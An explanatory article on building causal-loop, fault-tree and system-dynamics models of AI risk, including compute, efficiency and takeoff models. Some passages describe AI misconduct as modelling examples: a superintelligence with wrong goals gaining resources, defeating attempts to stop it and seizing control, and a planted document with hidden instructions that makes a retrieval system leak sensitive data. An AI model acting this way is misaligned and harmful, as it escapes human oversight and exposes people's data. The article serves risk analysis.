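# Causal-loop models of AI risk: how to build, read and judge them

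## What a causal graph of AI risk contains

A causal graph of AI risk is a diagram of the factors that affect the harm AI could do, with arrows from causes to effects. Some factors are physical, such as the number of chips in data centres, and others are political, such as how strictly governments regulate AI. The final outcomes include mass casualties and a takeover by AI systems. Researchers draw these graphs to show the steps of an argument, so that critics can point to the one they reject, or to find where a policy would have the most effect. A few also calculate the probability of an outcome. The conventions for these graphs are much older than the study of AI risk and come mostly from genetics, management science and statistics.

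### A small example

An example with six nodes and seven arrows is enough to show all the parts of a causal graph. Each node is a variable that can rise or fall. Investment is the money AI developers spend on hardware each year, compute is the computing power they have installed, and capability is how difficult a task their systems can complete. Revenue is what customers pay the developers each year, incidents are the number of harmful events each year, and restrictions are how strict the rules are on buying and running chips.

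| Arrow | Sign | The claim behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment → compute | + | More money buys more chips |
| Compute → capability | + | Developers with more chips train stronger systems |
| Capability → revenue | + | Customers pay more for stronger systems |
| Revenue → investment | + | Developers put their takings back into hardware |
| Capability → incidents | + | Stronger systems do more damage when they fail or someone misuses them |
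| Incidents → restrictions | + | Governments tighten the rules after harm |
| Restrictions → compute | − | Limits on chip sales leave developers with less hardware |

Any of the seven could be wrong, and a serious graph would need evidence for each, but this one is just a simple example for learning the notation.

### What an arrow claims

The arrow from compute to capability means that changing compute, with everything else held constant, would change capability. This is a stronger claim than saying that the two rise together. John Sterman, who directs the system dynamics group at MIT, illustrates the difference with ice cream and murder in *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, published in The Systems Thinker. Both increase in hot weather, but an arrow from ice-cream sales to murder would imply that a city could cut its murder rate by closing ice-cream stalls. Similarly, if growing capability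 increases both the number of AI-safety papers and the number of incidents, the two counts will rise together, but publishing fewer papers would not prevent incidents. Sterman adds that correlations reflect how a system has behaved so far and may break down when somebody tries a new policy. This matters because the graph is usually meant for testing new policies.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave "altering one node" an exact meaning. In the scheme that Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, sets out, every node has an equation

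x_i = f_i(pa_i, ε_i)

where pa_i stands for the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and ε_i for the influences that the modeller has left out. To intervene on a node is to strike out its equation, put a fixed value in its place and keep all the other equations as they were. On paper, that means rubbing out the arrows into the node and keeping the arrows out of it. If a treaty froze compute at today's level, investment and restrictions would no longer affect it, while compute would go on affecting capability exactly as before.

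Seeing restrictions and imposing them can have very different implications for the chance of an incident, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a serious incident has a 50% chance of occurring in a single year, too short a period for new rules to affect incidents. Governments impose restrictions with probability 60% if it occurs and 10% if it doesn't, so the overall chance of restrictions is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%. Someone who learns only that restrictions are in force should put the chance that an incident came first at 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. But if a government imposes the restrictions by decree, without waiting for an incident, the chance of an incident that year stays at 50%. The decree removes the arrow from incidents to restrictions, so the restrictions no longer provide any information about incidents.

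The arrows a modeller leaves out matter as much as the ones they draw. According to Pearl, the substantive assumptions of a diagram are "negative causal assertions", which are expressed by its missing arrows. The toy graph has no direct arrow from restrictions to capability, which implies that restrictions affect capability only through hardware. A law requiring developers to withhold certain abilities from their systems would make that assumption false. The graph also has no arrow from revenue to restrictions, which implies that companies never use their revenue to lobby over restrictions. Doubt about which nodes and arrows belong in a graph is called structural uncertainty, and estimating the numbers more carefully does not remove it.

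### Signs, chains and loops

The sign on an arrow gives the direction of the effect. Under the usual definition, which Ford (2019) follows in *A system dynamics glossary*, a plus means the target moves the same way as the source and a minus means it moves the opposite way. Some diagrams use S and O instead. This definition fails whenever the target was already moving for other reasons, which in AI is most of the time. For example, compute may keep growing while governments tighten restrictions on it. A reader who uses the definition will then think the minus sign is wrong, even if the restrictions slowed the growth.

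A better wording compares the target with what it would otherwise have been. A minus sign on the link from restrictions to compute means that tighter restrictions leave compute lower than it would otherwise be, whether or not it is still growing. Schaffernicht reports in *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics* that his business students in Chile strongly preferred the simple wording, and that it misled them. When he showed them one variable going up and another going down, most of them called the link negative. The correct sign was plus, because the second variable was higher than it would have been if the first had not risen.

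Some arrows have no clear sign. More capable systems make fewer mistakes on a given task, but people also trust them with more dangerous tasks, so more capability could mean more incidents or fewer. Sterman advises looking for two causal routes behind such an arrow and drawing both. Here, capability would lower the error rate per task and raise the stakes of the tasks people delegate, and each of those would have its own arrow to incidents. Many graphs also give each arrow a weight, a label or number for how strongly it acts, but a weight is of little use if the arrow has no clear sign.

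The sign of a chain is the product of the signs of its links. In the chain from incidents to restrictions to compute to capability, the links are positive, negative and positive, so the chain is negative. More incidents in a year lead to less capability than there would otherwise have been.

A chain that returns to its starting node is a loop, and its sign follows from the same multiplication. The toy graph has two loops. The first runs from investment to compute, capability, revenue and back to investment. It has no minus signs, so an extra dollar of investment leads to further investment. This is a reinforcing loop, which amplifies any change in its nodes, including a fall. If revenue collapses, investment, compute and capability fall too, which lowers revenue further. The second runs from compute to capability, incidents, restrictions and back to compute. It has one minus sign, so extra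 compute eventually puts downward pressure on compute. This is a balancing loop, which counteracts a change.

A loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs (including zero) and balancing if it has an odd number, because each minus reverses the direction of the change and two reversals cancel. For example, adding a lobbying node, with a plus from revenue and a minus to restrictions, creates a third loop that runs from compute to capability, revenue, lobbying, restrictions and back to compute. This loop has two minus signs, so it is reinforcing: more compute brings in more revenue, which funds lobbying that weakens the restrictions on compute. A reader might well mistake it for a balancing loop because it includes restrictions.

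Sterman calls counting the fast way, not the right way, because one wrong label or miscount gives the wrong answer. The right way is to imagine a small increase in one node and trace its effect, arrow by arrow, back to that node. Richardson's *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited* similarly recommends signing each arrow separately, always by asking what an increase in its source would do to its target. Beginners who sign the whole loop in one pass tend to write a plus wherever the target rises, even if it rose because its source fell.

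Balancing loops also have a goal, which is often missing from the diagram. Governments in the toy graph tighten rules in response to the gap between the number of incidents they see and the number they will tolerate. Sterman recommends drawing the goal as a separate node, because people then ask who sets it and what might change it. If the public got used to AI accidents, this loop would weaken even though none of the original seven arrows had changed.

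The signs on the links are not enough to determine which loop will have the larger effect. Capability raises compute through revenue and lowers it through restrictions, and the net effect depends on the strength and speed of each route. Ford uses the term "loop dominance" when a loop is strong enough to determine how part of the system behaves. Dominance can pass from one loop to another. Growth that starts out exponential and then flattens into an S-shape typically comes from a shift in dominance from a reinforcing loop to a balancing one. Leverage points, factors in which a small change would shift the behaviour of the whole system, are hard to find for the same reason. Schaffernicht is right that a loop diagram cannot show how a system will behave over time. But his conclusion that only experienced modellers should use loop diagrams and that teachers should drop them seems too harsh, because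 drawing one requires people to write down what they believe causes what.

### Stocks and flows

Part of the trouble is that nodes come in two types and most diagrams draw them alike. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bath. A flow is the rate at which it fills or drains. Ford calls stocks the memory of a system, and only flows can change them. Installed compute is a stock: purchases fill it and the scrapping of old chips drains it, so that

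compute next year = compute this year + purchases − retirements

Suppose developers start with 100 units of compute, scrap 10 a year, and buy 50 in the first year, 40 in the second and 30 in the third. Compute rises to 140, then 170, then 190 while purchases fall, although the arrow from purchases to compute carries a plus. If purchases had stayed at 50, compute would have reached 220, so the sign is correct under the "would otherwise have been" reading and false under the "same direction" one. Richardson's example is an epidemic, in which new infections per week can fall while the number of sick people keeps growing. He argues that the problem occurs at least once in every properly drawn loop, because every loop in such a model must contain a stock. He would keep the plus and minus signs and allow a plus to mean "adds to" and a minus to mean "subtracts from". He rejects the letters S and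 O because they have no such second meaning.

If restrictions caused that decline in purchases, they worked, but compute still nearly doubled. It would shrink only if purchases dropped below the 10 units that developers scrap each year. Restrictions are arguably a stock too, since a law stays in force until somebody repeals it, and they may keep holding compute down long after incidents have become rare. A legislature can take years to respond to an incident, and the reinforcing loop keeps running in the meantime. Modellers mark such a delay with two short parallel lines across the arrow.

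### Kinds of graph

The toy graph is a causal loop diagram. Other kinds of graph start with the same nodes and arrows and add features, but usually lose others.

| Kind of graph | What it adds | Loops allowed? | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal loop diagram | A sign on every arrow and a label on every loop | Yes | Do incidents slow the growth of compute or feed it? |
| Acyclic graph | A ban on closed chains, which permits exact rules for interventions | No | If a treaty capped compute this year, what would happen to incidents next year, and what data would an estimate need? |
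| Fault tree | One unwanted event at the top, with logical gates beneath it | No | Which combinations of failures are enough to cause a catastrophe? |
| Bayesian network | Probabilities for each node, given the state of its parents | No | How likely are restrictions, and if they exist, how likely is it that an incident came first? |
| System-dynamics model | Stocks, flows and equations | Yes | When does compute level off, and how high? |

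An acyclic graph can still represent feedback if the modeller gives every node a date. For example, compute in 2026 affects incidents in 2027, which affect restrictions in 2028, which affect compute in 2029, so no chain returns to its starting node. The graph then needs a separate copy of every node for each year.

A fault tree works backwards from a disaster. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes a layout in which each layer holds the events and conditions that could produce the layer above, joined by gates such as AND and OR. A tree for one of the toy graph's incidents might put "an AI system helps to cause mass harm" at the top. The layer below would hold "the system has a dangerous ability" and "safeguards fail", joined by an AND gate. Safeguards fail if the developer never installed them OR an attacker got round them. The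 tree shows that blocking either side of the AND gate prevents the disaster, but it can't show that the disaster, or a near miss, changes how governments behave afterwards.

A Bayesian network replaces the gates with probabilities, like the 60% and 10% in the example of restrictions above. The probability of any complete state of the network is the product, over all nodes, of each node's probability given its parents:

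P(x_1, …, x_n) = ∏ P(x_i | pa_i)

In *Seven methods for mapping systems*, Barbrook-Johnson and Penn (2023) note that nodes in these networks tend to have at most two incoming arrows. This keeps the number of probabilities manageable. A node with two yes-or-no parents needs four probabilities, while a node with ten needs 1,024, far more than any expert could sensibly supply. Adding decision nodes, whose values somebody chooses, turns the network into an influence diagram.

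Barbrook-Johnson and Penn say a causal loop diagram is often the first stage of a system-dynamics model, which has equations and can run as a simulation. They also list an intermediate form, the fuzzy cognitive map, in which factors and arrows have rough numerical values and the analyst computes how a change in one factor spreads to the rest. AI-risk graphs with weighted arrows are close to fuzzy cognitive maps, even if their makers call them something else.

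### Where the method came from

The geneticist Sewall Wright invented the first of these diagrams in 1918. His best-known case, retold by Dong (2024) in *Wright's path analysis*, was the coat colour of guinea pigs. Wright drew arrows from heredity, environment and accidents of development to coat colour, then combined measured correlations with Mendel's laws to work out the strength of each arrow. He multiplied the strengths along each path and added up the paths. In a randomly mating group, heredity accounted for about 42% of the variation and accidents of development for nearly all the rest. The method allowed no loops and depended on causal knowledge the user already had. Statisticians mostly ignored it, and when Wright restated the theory in *The Method of Path Coefficients* (1934), he complained that both its purpose and its procedure had been misunderstood. Social scientists took it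 up decades later, and Pearl's work in the 1990s extended it to nonlinear effects. Diagrams with feedback loops came from a separate field, system dynamics. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, the field began when Forrester worked through the hiring and layoff rules of General Electric's plants by hand and found that the rules, rather than the business cycle, made employment there unstable. Simulation languages followed in 1958 and 1959. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, treats Forrester's book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) as the founding work.

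Researchers were late to apply both traditions to AI risk. Barrett and Baum's 2016 model, ASI-PATH, combined a fault tree with influence diagrams. They left out probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain. MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks) later aimed to quantify a much larger graph. The AI Transition Model, part of the largely machine-written Longterm Wiki, gives its arrows signs and weights. In 2026, a system-dynamics model of pausing AI development brought Forrester's stocks and flows to the subject.

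## Choosing the outcome, the boundary and the variables

A modeller has to choose the outcome first, because it determines which causes belong in the graph. Graphs of AI risk usually end in an existential catastrophe, an AI takeover or an amount of harm above some threshold. Each of these needs a different graph, though people often treat them as the same outcome.

### Three possible outcomes

Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to design a pathogen, and the pandemic kills five million people. This is a catastrophe by the definition in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), which covers several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. It is not an AI takeover, since people stayed in charge throughout. It is probably not an existential catastrophe either. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh,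 2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in reserving that term for extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover, and humanity has recovered from worse pandemics. Now suppose AI systems permanently take control of every major government without killing anyone. That is a takeover and arguably an existential catastrophe, but it would not meet a threshold based only on deaths.

A threshold graph has to cover many causes, because anything that does enough damage counts. Attackers, accidents and AI systems with harmful goals each need their own routes to the outcome, but the graph can leave out whatever happens after the damage. The modeller also has to choose what kinds of damage to count. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) grades harm on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and defines each level separately for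 deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. A takeover graph covers fewer causes, and most of its nodes describe what the AI systems can do, what they have access to and whether people can still shut them down.

A graph of existential catastrophe has to continue past the disaster, because it matters whether the survivors recover. The research group Convergence Analysis drew one as a chain of six steps: somebody develops dangerous information, the information spreads, somebody puts it to use, a harmful event follows, civilisation collapses, and humanity never recovers. Extra arrows skip some of the steps. Military scientists could release a pathogen they had developed themselves, a laboratory accident needs no deliberate use, and a bad enough event could cause extinction without a collapse first. The later steps also change which policies look useful. Seed banks could help survivors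 restart farming after a collapse, but a graph that ended at five million deaths would not show that benefit.

A modeller can also put two outcomes in one graph and draw an arrow between them, which is often better than choosing one. For example, people disagree about whether a takeover would be permanent, or even bad. Defining takeover as an existential catastrophe hides that disagreement, while an arrow from one to the other lets people argue about that step separately.

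### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Two graphs can show different paths to the same outcome. Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, and accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irrecoverable collapse. Ord's definition of catastrophe requires "a single decisive event", which rules out the accumulative kind. The source of a decisive catastrophe is one superintelligent system that reaches nearly everything at once, whereas in the accumulative case many AI systems each damage some part of society, and the damage spreads and combines.

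Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative case with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation by AI assistants, insecure household devices, mass surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have worn down trust and stability. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

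A chain of events suits the decisive story well enough. Someone builds a superintelligence with the wrong goals, it gains resources, it defeats attempts to stop it, and humanity loses. The accumulative story needs at least one stock, because the effect of the blackout depends on how much damage had built up before it. An example with invented numbers shows why. Say society starts with 100 points of resilience. Disruptions remove 12 points a year, and repair restores 10% of whatever resilience is left, since weaker institutions are worse at repairing themselves:

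resilience next year = resilience this year − 12 + 0.1 × resilience this year

Resilience falls by 2 points in the first year but by nearly 5 in the tenth, and after twelve years it is about 57. A blackout that removes 60 points would leave resilience at 38 after the first year but reduce it to zero after the twelfth. If repair had stayed at 10 points a year, resilience would still be 76 after twelve years, and society would survive the blackout. An arrow of fixed strength from blackout to collapse cannot represent these differences. Kasirzadeh's version is harder still to represent this way, because trust, jobs and security are separate stocks that deplete one another.

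Decisive risk does not fit a chain perfectly, though. In Kasirzadeh's account, a superintelligence uses computing resources to become more capable, then uses that capability to get more resources, which is a reinforcing loop. A modeller can treat that loop as one step if it runs faster than anyone can respond. If it takes years, governments have time to react, and the graph needs both the loop and their reactions. So the choice between a chain and a set of stocks depends more on speed than on whether the AI is superintelligent. Convergence Analysis says it did not design its diagrams for slow catastrophes, feedback loops or interactions between risks.

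The weakest part of the accumulative hypothesis is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But COVID-19 shows only that shocks spread, and the world recovered from it. Chin's historical analogy for gradual loss of control also ends in recovery. Trading algorithms spread through the US stock market over years, and in May 2010 one large sell order set them off. Share indices lost almost $1 trillion and rebounded, all in less than half an hour. An accumulative graph should therefore have separate nodes for collapse and for failure to recover. It also needs a threshold at which collapse begins. Kasirzadeh leaves that to future work, along with the system-dynamics simulations that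 might help to find it.

### Tracing a pathway

After choosing the outcome, the modeller has to identify the steps that lead to it. Wisakanto and colleagues borrow a method from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate the probability of an accident by breaking it into a sequence of events. Their pathways start from a source, which can be an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge or its access to something such as the internet. The source creates a hazard, which leads through intermediate steps to harm to people, society or the environment. The paper uses the term "propagation operators" for the mechanisms by which a risk grows or changes along the way, such as accumulation and compounding.

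One of their examples is an attack on an AI system that answers questions by looking up documents in a store.

| Part of the pathway | What happens in the example |
|---|---|
| Source | The system can add outside documents to its store |
| First hazard | An attacker plants a document containing misleading data or hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The system processes the document and keeps it |
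| Propagation | A routine question brings the document up again, and the system acts on it |
| Final hazard | The system forwards sensitive data to an outsider |
| Where the harm falls | People's privacy and security |

Reading the table from top to bottom is forward tracing, which starts with what the system can do and works towards what could go wrong. Backward tracing starts with the leaked data and works back to what the leak required, as in a fault tree. The system needed access to the sensitive data, permission to send messages outside, and a tendency to treat text in a stored document as a command. The first two conditions are easy to miss when working forwards, and removing either one would stop the attack. For example, a system that cannot send messages outside cannot forward the data, however many poisoned documents it stores. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend tracing in both directions,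 partly to check whether the forward pass was complete.

Chin uses a simpler scheme with three parts: hazard, event and consequence. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. The scheme fits the first case much better, because displacing labour takes years and has effects along the way. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear, yet the pathway runs from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford to live, with no arrow back. Displaced workers could, for instance, vote for limits on AI, which would slow the displacement.

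Neither method can show that a graph is complete. Chin offers each pathway as one scenario among many and assigns no probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately cover many hazards in little depth, and their workbook was an early version in its first user tests. Both methods are still good ways to produce candidate nodes.

### What makes a good node

The steps of a pathway are events, while a causal loop diagram needs variables. "An attacker plants a document" either happens or doesn't. A variable behind it is the number of unchecked outside documents the system stores each day, which the developer can raise or lower.

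A good node can rise or fall, has a unit or at least an observable indicator, and does not contain another node in the graph. "Geopolitics" fails the first requirement, because nobody can say what more of it would mean. "Tension between the United States and China" can rise or fall, but it needs an indicator, such as the number of military incidents a year. Modellers most often overlook the third requirement, because a node can contain another one without sharing its name.

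The Longterm Wiki's *Racing Intensity*, an entry for a variable in its AI Transition Model, shows how this happens. Racing can rise or fall, but for its key measurement the entry lists how long safety evaluations take, how much of the budget goes to safety and how long developers delay deployment. If a company doubles its safety budget and halves its testing time, the entry gives no way to tell whether racing has gone up or down. All three measures also fall as racing gets more intense, so anyone who replaces the node with one of them has to reverse the sign of every arrow into or out of it. And if the graph has another node for safety spending, an arrow from racing to that node partly connects safety spending to itself.

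Splitting the node into a cause and its effects would be better. The cause might be the leader's lead time, and the effects might be weeks of safety testing and the share of spending that goes to safety. Lead time can be measured in months, but only once the modeller says which of the leader's capabilities the follower has to match.

The same wiki's list of 35 critical uncertainties does better on observables. Each variable comes with an estimate, a range and a way to resolve it, so a reader can check the estimate. One entry puts effective compute at the frontier at 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations in a training run). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of physical compute, and it lists 33 models at or above 10^25. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26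 FLOP, 50 times the wiki's figure.

Errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The Grok 4 figure relies on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. But even one of Epoch AI's more speculative methods, inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores, is off by a factor of only 2.2 on average. Grok 3 was the first model in the Epoch AI dataset to pass 10^26, in February 2025. The true frontier may well be higher than 5 × 10^26, because developers often keep their compute secret. Grok 4 was already the largest known run in September 2025, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025).

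The definition of effective compute makes the entry look even less accurate. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Algorithms have improved, so the effective figure should be higher than the physical one for any past base year. Algorithms would have to be 50 times less efficient than in the base year to turn Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 into 10^25. More plausibly, the entry refers to physical compute and is out of date. Epoch AI reports growth of about fivefold a year, so a factor of 50 corresponds to roughly two and a half years. The entry needs a base year and a date as well as a number.

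Effective compute also fails the third requirement if physical compute and algorithmic efficiency are in the same graph, because it is their product. With all three in the graph, an arrow from physical compute to capability has no clear meaning, because nobody can add chips while keeping both efficiency and effective compute constant. Drawing arrows to capability from both physical and effective compute also counts the same chips twice. The modeller can either calculate effective compute from the other two variables and let capability depend on it alone, or leave it out and draw arrows to capability from physical compute and efficiency.

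### Where to draw the boundary

Every graph leaves out most of the world, and an omission distorts the model most when it breaks a loop. In the toy graph of the previous section, incidents lead governments to restrict compute. If the modeller leaves out politics, restrictions become a fixed input, this balancing loop disappears, and compute grows too fast. Leaving out the economy removes the loop in which revenue pays for more hardware, so compute grows too slowly. A modeller who leaves out both can't assume that the two errors cancel.

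War is easy to leave out because it is not something an AI system does. Chin treats it as a second-order effect: competition to build AI raises tension between states, and almost any incident could then start a conflict. The pathway scheme fits war poorly, and Chin's entry for the event says only that anything could trigger it. But if the graph omits war, the only apparent downside of a policy of racing ahead of a rival is some rushed safety testing. The graph then leaves out the increased risk of conflict and the diplomatic measures that might reduce it, which have little to do with how a company develops its models.

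Kasirzadeh puts the economy, politics and the military inside the system and describes loops within and between them. In one, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. A graph confined to AI companies and their models would show surveillance at most as a use of AI and would leave out the escalation.

A wider boundary adds arrows that nobody can measure well. Wisakanto and colleagues say that assessors mostly rely on structured expert judgement for the societal steps of a pathway, since numerical models of those steps are often infeasible. A reasonable rule is to include a factor inside the boundary if it affects nodes already in the graph and they affect it in return. A factor that affects the graph but does not respond to it can be an input, with its assumed values stated. Which factors can be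 inputs depends on the period the graph covers. Over a single year, a modeller can often treat export rules and the state of the labour market as inputs. Over ten years, both will probably respond to what AI developers do, so they belong inside the boundary.

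## Modelling compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability

In a typical graph of AI risk, the branch from computing power to capability has the best data. Researchers can count chips, estimate the size of training runs and compare how much computation different methods need for the same result. There is much less evidence for the arrow from more capable AI back to faster AI research, which turns this branch into a loop.

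### Effective compute

Most quantitative models multiply algorithmic efficiency (A) by physical training compute (C) to get effective compute (E):

E = A × C

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, using methods that need a tenth as much computation as the base year's methods to get the same result. Then A is 10 and effective compute is 10^27.

Yearly growth rates multiply in the same way. If physical compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI reports, effective compute grows 15-fold a year when efficiency grows threefold and 30-fold when efficiency grows sixfold. After three years, effective compute is 3,375 times its original level in the first case and 27,000 times in the second.

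*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that current estimates of efficiency growth range even more widely. Ho and colleagues (2024) put it at threefold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put it at 2.5-fold for pretraining the largest models. For the whole training process, including the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful product, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold and Ho (2026) estimates tenfold. The table combines each figure with fivefold growth in physical compute.

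| Efficiency growth per year | What it covers | Effective compute growth per year | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Pretraining, largest models | 12.5× | 3.6 years |
| 3× | Pretraining | 15× | 3.4 years |
| 3.5× | Whole training process | 17.5× | 3.2 years |
| 6× | Illustration only | 30× | 2.7 years |
| 10× | Whole training process | 50× | 2.4 years |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. But the two estimates for the whole process differ nearly threefold, probably in part because data on recent models are poor. Developers have published little about their training compute since 2024. Analysts infer efficiency from the improvement that compute does not explain, so if they underestimate the compute behind a new model, they overestimate its efficiency. This method can also count gains from better training data as efficiency. Cunningham and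 colleagues cite an argument by Millidge (2025) that data account for most algorithmic progress. A modeller who accepts this argument should give data its own node, since a shortage of good data could slow efficiency even if research on algorithms continued.

The estimate of efficiency growth affects how much a limit on chips could achieve. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute contributes 59% of the growth in effective compute if efficiency triples each year, but 41% if efficiency grows tenfold each year. Stopping the growth of physical compute would not stop the rest, unless efficiency itself depends on compute.

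### When efficiency depends on scale

There is some evidence that algorithmic efficiency improves faster for larger models. Gundlach and colleagues argue that pretraining efficiency has grown 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. At those rates, efficiency would grow about 8-fold over five years for small models and 98-fold for the largest. Applying the large-model rate to a small model over that period would overstate its effective compute about 13-fold.

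This undermines the formula, which implies that algorithmic efficiency (A) could keep growing at its usual rate while physical compute (C) stayed fixed. If new methods save more computation in bigger training runs, some of the measured growth in efficiency happened only because the runs were getting bigger. A treaty that froze their size would then slow efficiency growth as well, and would hold back effective compute by more than the formula predicts. The graph therefore needs an arrow from physical compute to efficiency. The arrow's strength is unclear because Gundlach and colleagues' figures cover only pretraining.

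### Three models of takeoff

The growth rates in the table are also unlikely to stay constant if AI systems do more and more of the research. Several models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative, let the rates change over time.

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in 2023. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, but anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The model splits physical compute in two, because better chips and bigger budgets have different causes:

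effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

With human effort alone, Davidson expected effective compute to grow about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. Modelling human investment more fully, with more bottlenecks, lengthened that to 12 years. Davidson then added the loop by dividing research and the wider economy into many tasks and having AI take over more of them as effective compute grows. This automation increases research effort, which improves software and chips, though with diminishing returns. It also makes the economy richer, which pays for larger training runs. Adding the loop cut the estimate to five years.

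Running the model many times with different inputs gave a median of about three years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. Part of the fall from five years to three is not caused by the loop. In runs where full automation needs little compute, the gap between 20% and 100% automation must also be small, so AI crosses it sooner.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI development and the whole economy together. Investment pays for chips and research, which produce effective compute. Developers can use this compute to train better systems, which widens the range of tasks AI can do, or to run more copies of existing systems, which adds digital workers to the tasks AI can already do. Those workers raise economic output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. Building too much capacity at once adds costs, which slows the loop.

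In *GATE*, an imaginary planner sets investment to maximise people's long-run consumption. The model thus shows how much investment would be worthwhile, which may differ greatly from what companies do. The planner has no rivals, so the model excludes investment made to win a race. Davidson and Epoch AI both use a single efficiency figure for training runs of every size, which Epoch AI lists among GATE's limitations.

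The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows a single leading AI project. Davidson and Epoch AI both had to assume how much compute full automation would need, based on comparisons with the human brain. The AI Futures Project instead extrapolates the "time horizon" measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

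The model has three stages. In the first, AI gets better at coding until it can replace the project's entire coding staff, which lets the project run experiments faster. In the second, AI catches up with the best human researchers in what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is the ability to choose which experiments to run and learn from the results. In the third, AI does all the research, and progress either speeds up or slows down. Coding matters less with each stage because computing power for experiments runs short. Better taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment.

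| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI research, chip research and the economy | The whole economy | One leading AI project |
| How effective compute becomes ability | An assumed amount for full automation | An assumed amount for full automation | The trend in METR's time horizon |
| Main way AI speeds up AI | Takes over research tasks | Raises output, which pays for more investment | Writes code, then picks better experiments |
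| Left out | Data and delays in deployment | Data and productivity growth unrelated to AI | Chip research and automation of the economy |

The omissions in the last row can matter more than the numbers in the model. Eli Lifland, one of the developers of the AI Futures Model, used it to estimate a 43% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of full coding automation. Lifland's own estimate was 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the economy.

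### Does the loop speed up or slow down?

A much simpler model shows what decides whether research automation leads to acceleration. Suppose efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × R^p

where R is research input and k is a constant. The exponent p is how strongly progress responds to research, and b is how quickly ideas become harder to find as efficiency improves. If AI does the research, R rises with A. In the simplest case it rises in proportion, so that

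dA/dt = k × A^(1−b+p)

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of k × A^(p−b). Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(p−b), so each doubling takes 2^(b−p) times as long as the one before.

With b = 1 and p = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. With p = 0.7, each takes 1.23 times as long, so progress slows. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 5.8 years in the accelerating case and 30 years in the slowing one.

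Automating all AI research would not be enough for an explosion because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, ideas can become harder to find faster than the machines improve. I. J. Good, the mathematician who introduced the idea of an explosion in 1965, had thought one would certainly follow once machines could design better machines. The accelerating case can't continue forever. With p = 1.2, efficiency would become infinite after 7.7 years, so b or p would have to change before then.

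Research input need not rise in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues split the link between them into two arrows, one from efficiency to capability and one from capability to research input. They give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in the target for a 1% change in the source, and multiply the two. If the product is q, research input rises as A^q, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(b−pq) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if pq is greater than b.

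### Bottlenecks

A shortage of computing power for experiments lowers q. Suppose research input depends equally on AI labour and experiments:

R = labour^0.5 × experiments^0.5

If labour rises in proportion to A while the number of experiments stays fixed, q is 0.5. With b = 1 and p = 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.32 times as long as the last, so the fixed number of experiments turns acceleration into a slowdown. Progress would accelerate only if labour's exponent exceeded 0.83. If each unit of labour needed its own experiments and none were spare, q would fall to zero and each doubling would take twice as long as the last.

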